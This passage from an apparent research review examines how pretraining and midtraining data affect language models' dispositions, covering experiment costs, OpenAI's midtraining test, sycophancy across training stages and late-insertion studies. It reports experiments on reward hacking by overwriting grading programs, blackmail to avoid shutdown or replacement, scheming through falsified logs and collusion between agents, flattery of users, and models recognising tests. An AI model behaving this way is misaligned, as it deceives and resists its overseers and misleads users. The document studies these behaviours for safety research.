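Tice and colleagues describe a loss of 2 to 4 points as minimal. Developers who choose data by its effect on benchmarks might disagree, since they often adopt a filter for a smaller gain. Some of the loss is probably unrelated to the documents' message, because including misalignment documents throughout training produced a similar average of 46 percent.

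The individual scores are also erratic. Training on alignment documents throughout lowered the PIQA score by 11 points with unfiltered data but not with filtered data, while the GSM8K score fell much further with filtering than without it. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to say how much of this is chance. The researchers add that DCLM's creators tuned the corpus for several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

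### What it costs to repeat the experiment

One complete run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100-class chips, or $35,000 at the researchers' estimate of $1.75 an hour. Four runs would cost $140,000, although the team saved some money by reusing the unfiltered model's pretraining from *Deep Ignorance*. The documents were cheap, at about $500 per billion tokens for those written by commercial models.

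Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Pretraining and midtraining one 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens therefore takes 2.3 × 10²² operations, and training an Olmix proxy with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens takes 5.4 × 10¹⁷. One run needs about 42,000 times as much compute as one proxy. Measured times give a similar ratio. *LinMix* (2026), a study of another method for choosing mixtures, reports 0.2 GPU-hours for a 30-million-parameter proxy on 1 billion tokens, which implies about 0.6 GPU-hours for 3 billion tokens and a ratio of roughly 33,000.

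If scores vary by 2 points between seeds, detecting a 2-point difference between two datasets takes 16 seeds per dataset. At this model size, the 32 runs would take 640,000 H100-hours and cost $1.1 million. Two or three seeds per dataset, or 80,000 to 120,000 H100-hours, would probably be enough to detect the 6-point effect of the misalignment documents. Differences between ordinary candidate mixtures may well be closer to 2 points than to 36, since nobody designs such mixtures to change how a model behaves as an AI.

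Published compute budgets show which open projects could have run this experiment. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used an estimated 80,000 H100-hours on ablation models, enough to run the Alignment Pretraining experiment four times. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives the budget for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its developers ran over 100 ablations, many of them on a 1-billion-parameter model that took about 300 H100-hours to train. They reused FineWeb's benchmarks, except SocialIQA, which they found too noisy, and added tests of mathematics, programming and long documents.

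*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's final training runs took about 1.49 million GPU-hours and its development another 6.85 million. The last column below divides each budget by 20,000 hours. The chips differ somewhat between projects, so the comparison is approximate.

| Budget | GPU-hours | Equivalent 6.9-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|
| LinMix, whole project | 51,000 | 2.6 |
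| FineWeb, all ablations | 80,000 | 4 |
| SmolLM3, pretraining and midtraining ablations | 115,200 | 6 |
| SmolLM3, whole project | 437,760 | 22 |
| Two datasets with 16 seeds each | 640,000 | 32 |
| Olmo 3, development | 6,850,000 | 342 |

Older projects faced the same limits with slower chips. *Pythia*, a suite of open models, was partly a data ablation. Its developers trained every size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile with and without duplicate documents. *Pythia* (2023) reports that a single 6.9-billion-parameter run took 33,500 hours on the earlier A100 chip. The whole project took 544,280 hours, partly because the developers trained each size twice.

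The 32-run experiment would therefore cost more than the entire SmolLM3 project. A small safety group could not afford it, and Geodesic Research, the group behind the study, has since turned to midtraining larger existing models, according to O'Brien. The experiment would have added about 9 percent to the Allen Institute's cost of developing Olmo 3. The Institute was already training models of the right size, since *Olmo 3* reports that the team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model. The 32 runs would take 26 days on the cluster of 1,024 H100s that trained the larger model. DataDecide used more compute, 820,000 H100-hours, to compare corpora on capability benchmarks.

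## Whether pretraining effects survive later training: OpenAI's test and a study of sycophancy

The public uses the finished assistant, so a difference between base models matters only if some of it survives post-training. If post-training decides how an assistant behaves, developers should choose pretraining data for capability alone and have no reason to measure dispositions, even if they accept every result so far.

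A simple ratio shows what is in dispute. Let *d*_base be the difference in a disposition between base models trained on two corpora, and *d*_final the difference after both receive the same post-training:

persistence = *d*_final/*d*_base

A persistence of 1 means the whole difference survives, 0 means post-training erases it, and a negative value means the order reverses. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, persistence was about 0.6 for the alignment documents, about 0.3 for the filtering of AI text, and −1.3 for the misalignment documents. For adding 4chan posts to Olmo-1B's training data, it was −1.4 on the Toxigen prompts.

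Choosing data for capability alone makes sense if post-training usually removes almost all of pretraining's effect on dispositions. The less of the effect survives, the harder it is to detect. If results vary between seeds by 2 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes four seeds per corpus. If post-training halves that difference, detecting it takes 16 seeds per corpus.

The positive values come from models that had fairly light post-training, much less than large developers do. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than 1 percent of the data their base models had been trained on, followed by preference training but no reinforcement learning.

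### The argument that post-training decides

The AI Futures Project argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values. The group was replying to some readers of its scenario *AI 2027*, who had warned that stories about hostile AI could cause the behaviour they describe. The reply divides post-training into two parts. In one, developers reward answers that match the values they want. In the other, models practise on problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, and developers reward whatever solves them.

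The main evidence for the first part is the behaviour of Claude 4, then the current version. Claude mostly acted like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. It also seemed to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. The group attributes even unintended behaviour, such as sycophancy, mainly to what post-training rewarded.

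The essay cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that reasoning training would grow from between 1 and 10 percent of training compute to 50 percent by 2026. Minder and colleagues report that some laboratories already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The AI Futures Project expects reasoning training to influence models' values more as its compute grows, but admits that it knows of no formal argument for this. It does not find the prospect reassuring, because it thinks practice on hard problems will teach models to pursue success and power.

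The essay's argument also applies to data ablations, though the essay is not about them. A developer can redo post-training within days if the assistant turns out too flattering, but a base model that never learned chemistry needs far more training to catch up. On this view, developers should use pretraining to teach knowledge and post-training to shape behavior.

The evidence from Claude shows that post-training can establish an assistant's general character, but not that two candidate corpora would lead to the same rate of flattery. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude with a copy trained on different text. The group also suggests that if self-fulfilling misalignment turns out to matter, companies can remove the relevant stories or add a million stories about well-behaved AI. A company would need to measure the stories' effect to know whether either step was worthwhile.

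### What survived in Anthropic's experiment

The essay's experimental evidence comes from *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as changing the program that grades the answer. The researchers took pretrained models at Anthropic and trained them further on invented documents. One set (150 million tokens) described Claude as a habitual reward hacker, and the other (92 million) said that Claude never reward hacks. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking.

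For the largest model in one series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. The researchers then applied several kinds of post-training to Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Some used example conversations, and others used reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The AI Futures Project emphasises that post-training removed the worst effects, which is largely true. Attempts to overwrite the grading program, already rare at 0.09 percent of cases, fell to zero or close to it. But some milder effects remained. Reward hacking stayed slightly more common after every kind of post-training, though some of those differences may be due to chance. The documents also continued to affect how often the model adopted a user's political views, except after training on Anthropic's production mix of example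 conversations. Hu and colleagues expect the effects to weaken further if both kinds of post-training are used in sequence, as they would be for a real product.

Another experiment suggests that low persistence can be misleading. The researchers trained models on example conversations until all of them reasoned very little about how to obtain reward. They then placed the models in an environment that rewarded hacking. All the models learned to hack, but those that had been trained on text about Claude as a reward hacker reasoned about reward far more often. Testing the models before this last stage would have shown almost no difference between them, although they had learned different things.

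### OpenAI's experiment

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of the documents by Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released the year before. The researchers started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and made three versions:

1. One trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, or about 340 million tokens.
2. One trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that misbehave.
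3. One that skipped this stage.

All three versions then received the same reasoning post-training on mathematics, programming and questions that require reasoning. They were trained first on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three versions performed about equally well on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on programming problems from Codeforces.

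The researchers then ran three groups of alignment tests, asking the models to reason before they answered or acted.

| Tests | Good-behaviour versus misbehaviour documents | Comparison with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining* | Good-behaviour documents gave better scores | The model without documents came between the other two |
| Seven chat tests | Similar scores on five tests, and one win each on the others | Both sets of documents gave equal or better scores |
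| Agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models scored much better. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are less similar to the documents.

The chat tests included a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement, requests that conflict with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception. The model trained on text about good behaviour did better in the blackmail scenario, while the one trained on text about misbehaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

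For the agentic tests, the researchers used programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating, and tasks designed to reveal scheming, or secret rule-breaking. The model trained on good-behaviour documents scored best on two of the scheming tests, one about falsified logs and one about collusion between AI agents, and worst on a third, about checking a long document.

On the chat and agentic tests, reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although it included no safety training. This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that reasoning training strongly influences behaviour. It does not support the prediction that such training makes models worse, at least for this model and these tasks.

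### How to read the similar chat scores

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped in chat because they made AI alignment a more prominent subject for the model. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to avoid misbehaviour faster if the model can already recognise it. The toxicity results, in which exposure to 4chan made later correction easier, would fit this explanation.

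The design also cannot separate the effect of reading about AI from the effect of further training on short, tidy documents, because the third model had no extra training stage. A fourth model, trained on 340 million tokens of similar documents about gardening or law, would have distinguished the two.

The documents might also have taught the models to recognise a test. A model that has read thousands of stories about AI systems facing temptation could notice when it is being tested in a similar situation and behave accordingly. OpenAI lists this as a question for future work, along with the possibility that such training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers also warn that 340 million tokens may be too few, and note that they tried only one style of document. Examples of good behaviour, or explanations of a model's rules, might carry over better than stories.

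Each version had only one run, so the experiment cannot show how much of the variation between individual tests is due to chance. The average is more informative, and it gives developers little reason to expect these particular documents to make an agent safer.

### What a midtraining test cannot show about pretraining

OpenAI chose to change midtraining because that is easier to try safely than changing pretraining, but noted that earlier changes might last longer. Tice and colleagues found that including misalignment documents throughout training lowered the finished model's misalignment rate, while including them only in midtraining raised it.

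Minder and colleagues tested timing more carefully with their first-person comments on values. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the last part of pretraining, which they call midtraining. They repeated the surrounding documents in the second model's input but trained it only on the comments, so that both models learned from the same tokens in a different order.

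On moral dilemmas involving AI, models trained on the comments from the start scored about 4 points higher than models given them late at the smaller scale, and 19 points higher at the larger. Adding the comments late did not improve the larger model's choices, so a developer who tried them only in midtraining would have concluded that they do not affect such choices.

For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to obtain harmful replies), by contrast, late comments worked as well as early ones, or slightly better. The best time to add text therefore depends on the disposition, and a failure in midtraining is weak evidence of what the same text would do earlier.

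The early advantage also depended on post-training. It appeared in the dilemmas only when the example conversations came from the same list of values as the comments. Most of it disappeared when the conversations used the original answers from public datasets. Minder and colleagues call this link between the trained character and the assistant persona "binding". *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, in which the same fine-tuning leads to different values depending on the documents the model was trained on beforehand.

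Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent hardly changed the dilemma results. The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models trained on the comments early got worse at the dilemmas but still did better than the others. In every model, the success rate of attacks using simple harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored the models' resistance to these requests.

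Minder and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their results do not contradict OpenAI's. They also worked with much smaller models and ran one seed per version. Neither experiment establishes what happens to an early change in the data after extensive reinforcement learning, which a large developer would want to know.

OpenAI's experiment also covered little of the possible variation in a corpus. For a run of 1 trillion tokens, one of the Olmix mixtures reduced web pages on politics from 9.8 to 1.2 percent of the text. That removes 86 billion tokens, about 250 times as many as OpenAI added. Each of those tokens probably matters far less to tests of how an AI behaves, because political web pages contain less about how an AI should behave.

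### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Researchers most often blame sycophancy on preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by testing Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion) at each training stage for which developers had released a copy. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, whose pretraining data is not public.

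The researchers used three tests. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces objections ranging from a plain contradiction to a citation of an invented academic paper. The score is the share of objections that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The Perez questions, which Canale also used, measure how often a model sides with a user who has stated an opinion. ELEPHANT gives the model requests for advice and measures how often it comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

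| Test | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% |
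| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |

After training on example conversations, every model already had at least 85 percent of its final score. Preference training then raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 85 percent figure somewhat overstates the support for this conclusion, because a neutral model would score 50 on the Perez questions, not zero. Measured from 50, the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 showed 68 percent of the final model's sycophancy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which came after preference training, added 11.7 points, most of the remaining increase. Reinforcement learning can therefore affect sycophancy substantially, as the AI Futures Project would expect, although the same stage added only 1.5 points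 to Tülu 3's score.

Training on example conversations is part of post-training, so the study is evidence against blaming preferences for sycophancy, but much weaker evidence against the view that post-training decides behaviour. On ELEPHANT, training on example conversations produced the largest increase in sycophancy in all three models. People answering the same open-ended requests for advice comforted the user 19 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 89 percent for the finished models.

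### What the base scores mean

Every base model scores higher than the assistant built from it on SycEval and lower on the other two tests. Some of the high SycEval scores may come from how the researchers had to test base models. After each objection, the SycEval prompt for base models ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which invites a change. Models with a chat format received the objection without that label. A base model that continues the text sensibly may therefore give a new answer even if it has no tendency to defer.

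Incoherent replies caused a second problem. The base models' ELEPHANT scores in the table cover only coherent and relevant replies, which made up 15 to 48 percent of the total, depending on the model and the questions. Counting all replies lowers Olmo 3's score from 52.9 to 36.9 and Tülu 3's from 47.5 to 37.6, which reverses the order of the two models. If they had been candidates in a data ablation, the choice between them would have depended on whether the researchers discarded the incoherent or irrelevant replies.

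In another part of ELEPHANT, the models read posts from a forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models could reply only that the writer was or was not at fault. The Olmo 3 base model excused the writer 99.7 percent of the time and the SmolLM3 base model 0.2 percent. Yang and colleagues note that base models gave nearly the same label whatever the post said. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects a tendency to give one label rather than a difference in character.

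### Stages are not corpora

Yang and colleagues compared successive copies of the same model rather than models trained on different corpora. Their study can therefore show when sycophancy appears, but not whether a different corpus would have led to less of it in the finished assistant.

If every base model scored 70 and every finished assistant scored 90, whatever the corpus, most of the final score would be present before post-training, but changing the corpus would not affect it. If every base model instead scored 50, and the finished assistants scored 70 or 90 depending on the corpus, someone who tested a single model at each stage would attribute the increase to post-training, even though the corpus determined its size.

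The three base models have almost identical Perez scores, between 71.4 and 72.1, despite their different training data. Either ordinary corpora hardly affect this kind of agreement, or the test mostly measures a tendency that all language models learn, such as continuing a prompt with text that agrees with it. On the other two tests, Olmo 3 has the highest score both as a base model and as a finished assistant, while the order of the other two models reverses. Three models that differ in size, data and post-training are too few to establish a pattern.

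The researchers also looked for the sources of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each finished model's internal activity that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of training text activated it. In every model, pretraining text scored below the average for all the training data, and the four highest-scoring datasets all consisted of example conversations. The models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of these examples as preference pairs.

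This suggests that pretraining corpora contain little of the flattery that people dislike in assistants. But the method averages over a whole document, so one flattering reply in a long forum thread would barely affect the score. Yang and colleagues also say that the scores do not prove causation. Preferences may also have shaped the example conversations indirectly, because other companies' assistants, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of them.

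### Values, refusals and reward models

Changes in values can be hard to interpret even when researchers know the training stage at which they occur. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked how the values Olmo 3 expresses changed during post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during training on example conversations and weaker during direct preference optimisation.

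The researchers predicted the second change without training a model. For each preference pair, they took the difference in the model's internal activity between the preferred and rejected replies and measured how far it pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual ones.

Most of the change occurred because Olmo 3 refused fewer requests. Suppose a test counts a refusal as a sign of caution, respect for the law and concern for children. If a model's refusal rate falls from 30 to 15 percent, its scores for all three values fall together, even if it weighs them as before when it answers. Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected this one tendency rather than many separate values. Researchers running a data ablation could make the same mistake and report that a corpus weakens a dozen values when it only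 makes the model more willing to comply.

This study also follows a single model through its training stages. It shows that preference training can undo part of the effect of training on example conversations, so post-training does not push behaviour steadily in one direction. The study does not measure how much the final result depends on the pretraining corpus.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* comes closer to measuring whether pretraining effects persist, because its researchers gave different starting models the same later training. They turned small Llama and Gemma models into reward models using the same 77,000 preference pairs. The Llama models favored words about achievement, while the Gemma models favored words about relationships. This gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

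In runs with other preference data, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference between reward models based on Llama and those based on Gemma, but a gap remained between these and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen. A different training method that preserves more of the original model left a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so their pretraining text may not have caused these differences.

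Still, the result complicates the idea that pretraining and post-training are separate influences. Developers use reward models to decide which replies to reinforce. If they build the reward model from their own base model, a preference learned in pretraining can affect both the assistant and the scores that train it.

### Which dispositions last

The experiments that changed a model's documents and then trained it further cover different dispositions:

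| Disposition | When the model read the documents | Later training | Did the difference last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in scenarios like those in the documents (OpenAI) | Midtraining | Reasoning, without safety training | Yes, but it was small |
| Rule-breaking and cheating by agents (OpenAI) | Midtraining | Reasoning, without safety training | Not on average |
| Overwriting a grading program (Hu and colleagues) | After pretraining | Example conversations or reinforcement learning | Almost entirely removed |
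| Agreement with a user's politics (Hu and colleagues) | After pretraining | Example conversations or reinforcement learning | In most cases |
| Choices in AI dilemmas (Minder and colleagues) | Throughout pretraining | Example conversations | Yes, if the conversations matched |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (Minder and colleagues) | Pretraining or midtraining | Example conversations | Yes, until further training without safety examples |

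The results are compatible partly because post-training most affects the behaviour it targets. Training a model to give honest and harmless replies directly discourages it from trying to sabotage a grading program. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used mostly concerned dangerous requests, and training on them left much of the difference in choices about power and oversight. A developer can reasonably ignore a difference between corpora if post-training targets that behaviour and later tests confirm that the difference has gone. Ignoring a difference is riskier when nobody has thought to train the behaviour.

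OpenAI's agentic tests also do not distinguish well between a failure to persist and a failure to generalise. Reasoning training may have erased an effect of the documents, or stories about AI may never have influenced how the model acts with tools. A model fresh from midtraining probably cannot carry out most of these tasks, so researchers cannot measure *d*_base or calculate the persistence ratio. On the multiple-choice questions, where the documents clearly had an effect, some of it survived reinforcement learning.

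None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on each of two ordinary candidate pretraining mixtures, then put both models through full safety training and reinforcement learning. A developer would need that comparison to justify ignoring dispositions, and it would also show which dispositions to measure.

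## Proposals for measuring dispositions at lower cost

The most direct test would be to pretrain a large model on each of two candidate mixtures and put both models through full post-training. At the scale of *Alignment Pretraining*, the two runs would take about 40,000 GPU-hours even without reinforcement learning, and a developer would need new runs for every new pair of mixtures. Researchers can get part of the answer with less compute by changing the data late in an existing model's training, testing models that others have already trained on different corpora, giving their ablation models a short round of post-training before testing them, or predicting the effect of a corpus from its text.

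### Changing the data late in training

In a late-insertion experiment, researchers take an existing model, train copies of it on different documents and compare the copies. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, turned to this method partly because it found that midtraining can be sufficient. Starting from existing models also lets the group study far more capable models. It now mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. AI companies also told the group that they can adopt changes to midtraining more easily than changes to pretraining, which require training a model from scratch.

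In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an estimated 1/800 of the compute used for one model in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters (12 billion active), on 190 million tokens of invented documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. By the usual estimate, 6 × active parameters × tokens, this takes 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

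In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues used documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two copies of a model learned the same preferences about cheese from example conversations. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy later favoured pro-American policies, while the second favoured accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

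The main safety test used scenarios in which an AI agent can resort to blackmail or espionage after learning that it will soon be shut down. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results. The table shows their misalignment rates.

| Model | Before fine-tuning on the spec | Fine-tuning alone | Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.4% | 47.9% | 3.3% |
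| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 14.0% | 10.7% |

Midtraining made a very large difference to Qwen2.5 and a small one to Qwen3, because fine-tuning alone had already removed most of Qwen3's misalignment. Results from one base model therefore do not reliably predict results from another. The Decoder reports that Li, Wichers and colleagues did not test the method against reinforcement learning.

The effect was also fragile. When Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 with 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples replaced by examples of the opposite behaviour, the midtrained model's misalignment rate rose from 6 to 31 percent. The model without midtraining had a rate of 65 percent after the same change. When 20 percent of the examples were replaced, the midtrained model's rate was back at 67 percent.

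Their own main experiment used an AI clerk that assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 percent. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so a test that only asked about the model's principles would have missed the change.

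Midtraining a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on up to 50 million tokens had no effect on the clerk's choices. Midtraining a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control model trained on unrelated documents when measured after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. OpenAI's midtraining experiment had no such control. Most conditions had only one seed.

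### Animal welfare and political stance

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study compassion for animals partly because it gets little attention in ordinary post-training, which makes the effects of new data easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions, and another model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it suggests ways to reduce harm. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

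| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Persistence, the share of the original difference that survives, was 0.17 after 2,500 examples and about 0.01 after 5,000. The paper lists survival through later fine-tuning among its contributions, but the ANIMA scores contradict this. However, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, both before and after instruction tuning.

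The two copies in the table differ in the amount of relevant training data as well as its format. Training on documents used 5.12 million relevant tokens, while training the other copy used 0.19 million. The choice of model to write the documents also matters. With the same template, documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7 percent, and documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 led to 38.4 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but an 8-point difference from such an incidental choice is larger than many effects that researchers hope to detect.

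Political stance is the disposition most clearly tied to text that developers already use. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for text from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

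They then pretrained Llama-2-13b further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese prompts about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent. The change also appeared with prompts in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

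This is good evidence that a kind of text found in ordinary corpora can change a model's stance, but weaker evidence about how much a finished assistant's stance depends on that text, because the model was trained on the documents last and had no post-training afterwards in the reported comparison. Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models, and human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3 percent of comparisons. That fits the explanation, but the two languages differ in much more than state media. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but in a follow-up, *state media llm*, one of the researchers reports that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases substantially more often, so the text is probably still in training data.

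### What late insertion cannot reveal about a mixture

Late insertion suits Geodesic's aim of finding text that makes a model safer. It is less suited to a developer choosing a mixture, who needs to know the effect of changing the shares of many kinds of text at once, often by removing some of them. Researchers can test the effect of training a finished base model on more political web pages, but not the effect of removing pages it has already learned from.

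Timing can also increase or reduce the measured effect. A late test would have exaggerated the influence of Tice and colleagues' documents on base models, but missed the effect of Minder and colleagues' comments on the larger model's choices in AI dilemmas.

A closer substitute is to continue training one base model on each of the two full mixtures. Each run of ten billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations for a model with 7 billion parameters, about 1/55 of the compute for a run in *Alignment Pretraining*. That may be long enough, since Tice and colleagues found that base models usually reached their final misalignment rates relatively early in midtraining. But that study used documents written to have a strong effect. Two ordinary mixtures would probably make the models diverge more slowly, and the training they share would reduce the difference between them.

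### Testing models that already exist

Researchers can avoid training altogether by testing public models that were trained on different data. For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora, with three seeds each and otherwise the same training. The Allen Institute for AI released more than 30,000 checkpoints, and the team also released the data and evaluations so that others could study how to choose corpora. No published study appears to have tested these models' dispositions.

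Such a study would take very little compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The misalignment test from *Alignment Pretraining* has 4,174 questions, each in eight versions, which comes to about 10 million tokens if a prompt averages 300 tokens. Testing all 75 of DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter models would take 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.25 percent of the compute for training one of them.

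The results would show how much disposition scores vary between seeds, a figure that researchers otherwise have to borrow from capability benchmarks. With 25 corpora and three seeds each, they could estimate the standard deviation to within about 10 percent. They could also separate the effect of the corpus from chance:

variance of the corpus averages = σ²_corpus + σ²_seed/3

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points across the 25 averages and 2 points across seeds. Then σ_corpus is √(9 − 4/3), or 2.8 points, and the true difference between two randomly chosen corpora would average about 3 points. If σ_corpus were near zero on a test that the models had been shown to understand, developers would have a good reason not to worry about that disposition when choosing among corpora like these. Researchers could also check whether the smaller DataDecide models rank the corpora in the same order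 as the larger ones, as Magnusson and colleagues did for capabilities.

The closest precedent is the study by Held and colleagues, who put questions about AI risk to models trained on three corpora. Other work has tested existing models without isolating the effect of the data. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared a model trained on its own corpus with popular base models such as Llama and Mistral, and found similar levels of toxicity and bias. Those models also differ in size, architecture and training, and these differences could have cancelled out effects of the data.

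*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared training objectives while keeping the data the same. Some of its models learned to fill in missing words and others to predict the next word. On a bias test, the first group chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. The standard version of the test requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, which was too hard for most of the small models, so the researchers only measured which pronoun each model chose. DataDecide's models would probably need similar simplifications.

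The main weakness of using existing suites is that the models are small. Finding no differences between them might mean only that they are too weak to show any. The 25 corpora also don't include a developer's own candidate mixtures. The suites are therefore more useful for learning which disposition tests work than for choosing a mixture.

### Giving every model the same short post-training

Many of the problems with testing base models arise because they have no settled persona and often ignore the format of a question. A developer could use identical post-training to turn every ablation model into a simple assistant, and then test the assistants. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) provides some support for this approach. It found that instruction-tuned models gave steadier results than base models on five of six traits when researchers repeated their prompts. The instruction-tuned models'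 personality scores were also more consistently related to their self-regulation scores, as they are in people.

The extra training takes little compute. Baines and colleagues trained all their midtrained models on the same 100 million tokens of instruction data, about a tenth of what the full Olmo 3 recipe uses. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 0.1 percent of the compute for pretraining it on 100 billion tokens. Training all 75 of DataDecide's largest models this way would take less than a tenth of the compute of one such pretraining run.

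Minder and colleagues used this design in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They pretrained five versions of each model. Four received first-person comments on values early in pretraining, late, both early and late, or not at all. For the fifth, the researchers filtered out harmful documents. They then trained all five on the same 300,000 conversations, 10 percent of which concerned safety, so differences between the finished assistants came from pretraining or chance.

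One of their experiments clearly shows that a trait of the assistant came from its pretraining data. The pretraining comments and the post-training conversations both cite numbered articles from a list of values. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a given article, repeated the post-training, and tested the models on prompts that called for that article. Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article at 21 percent of their usual rate, on average. Models pretrained without comments never cited it.

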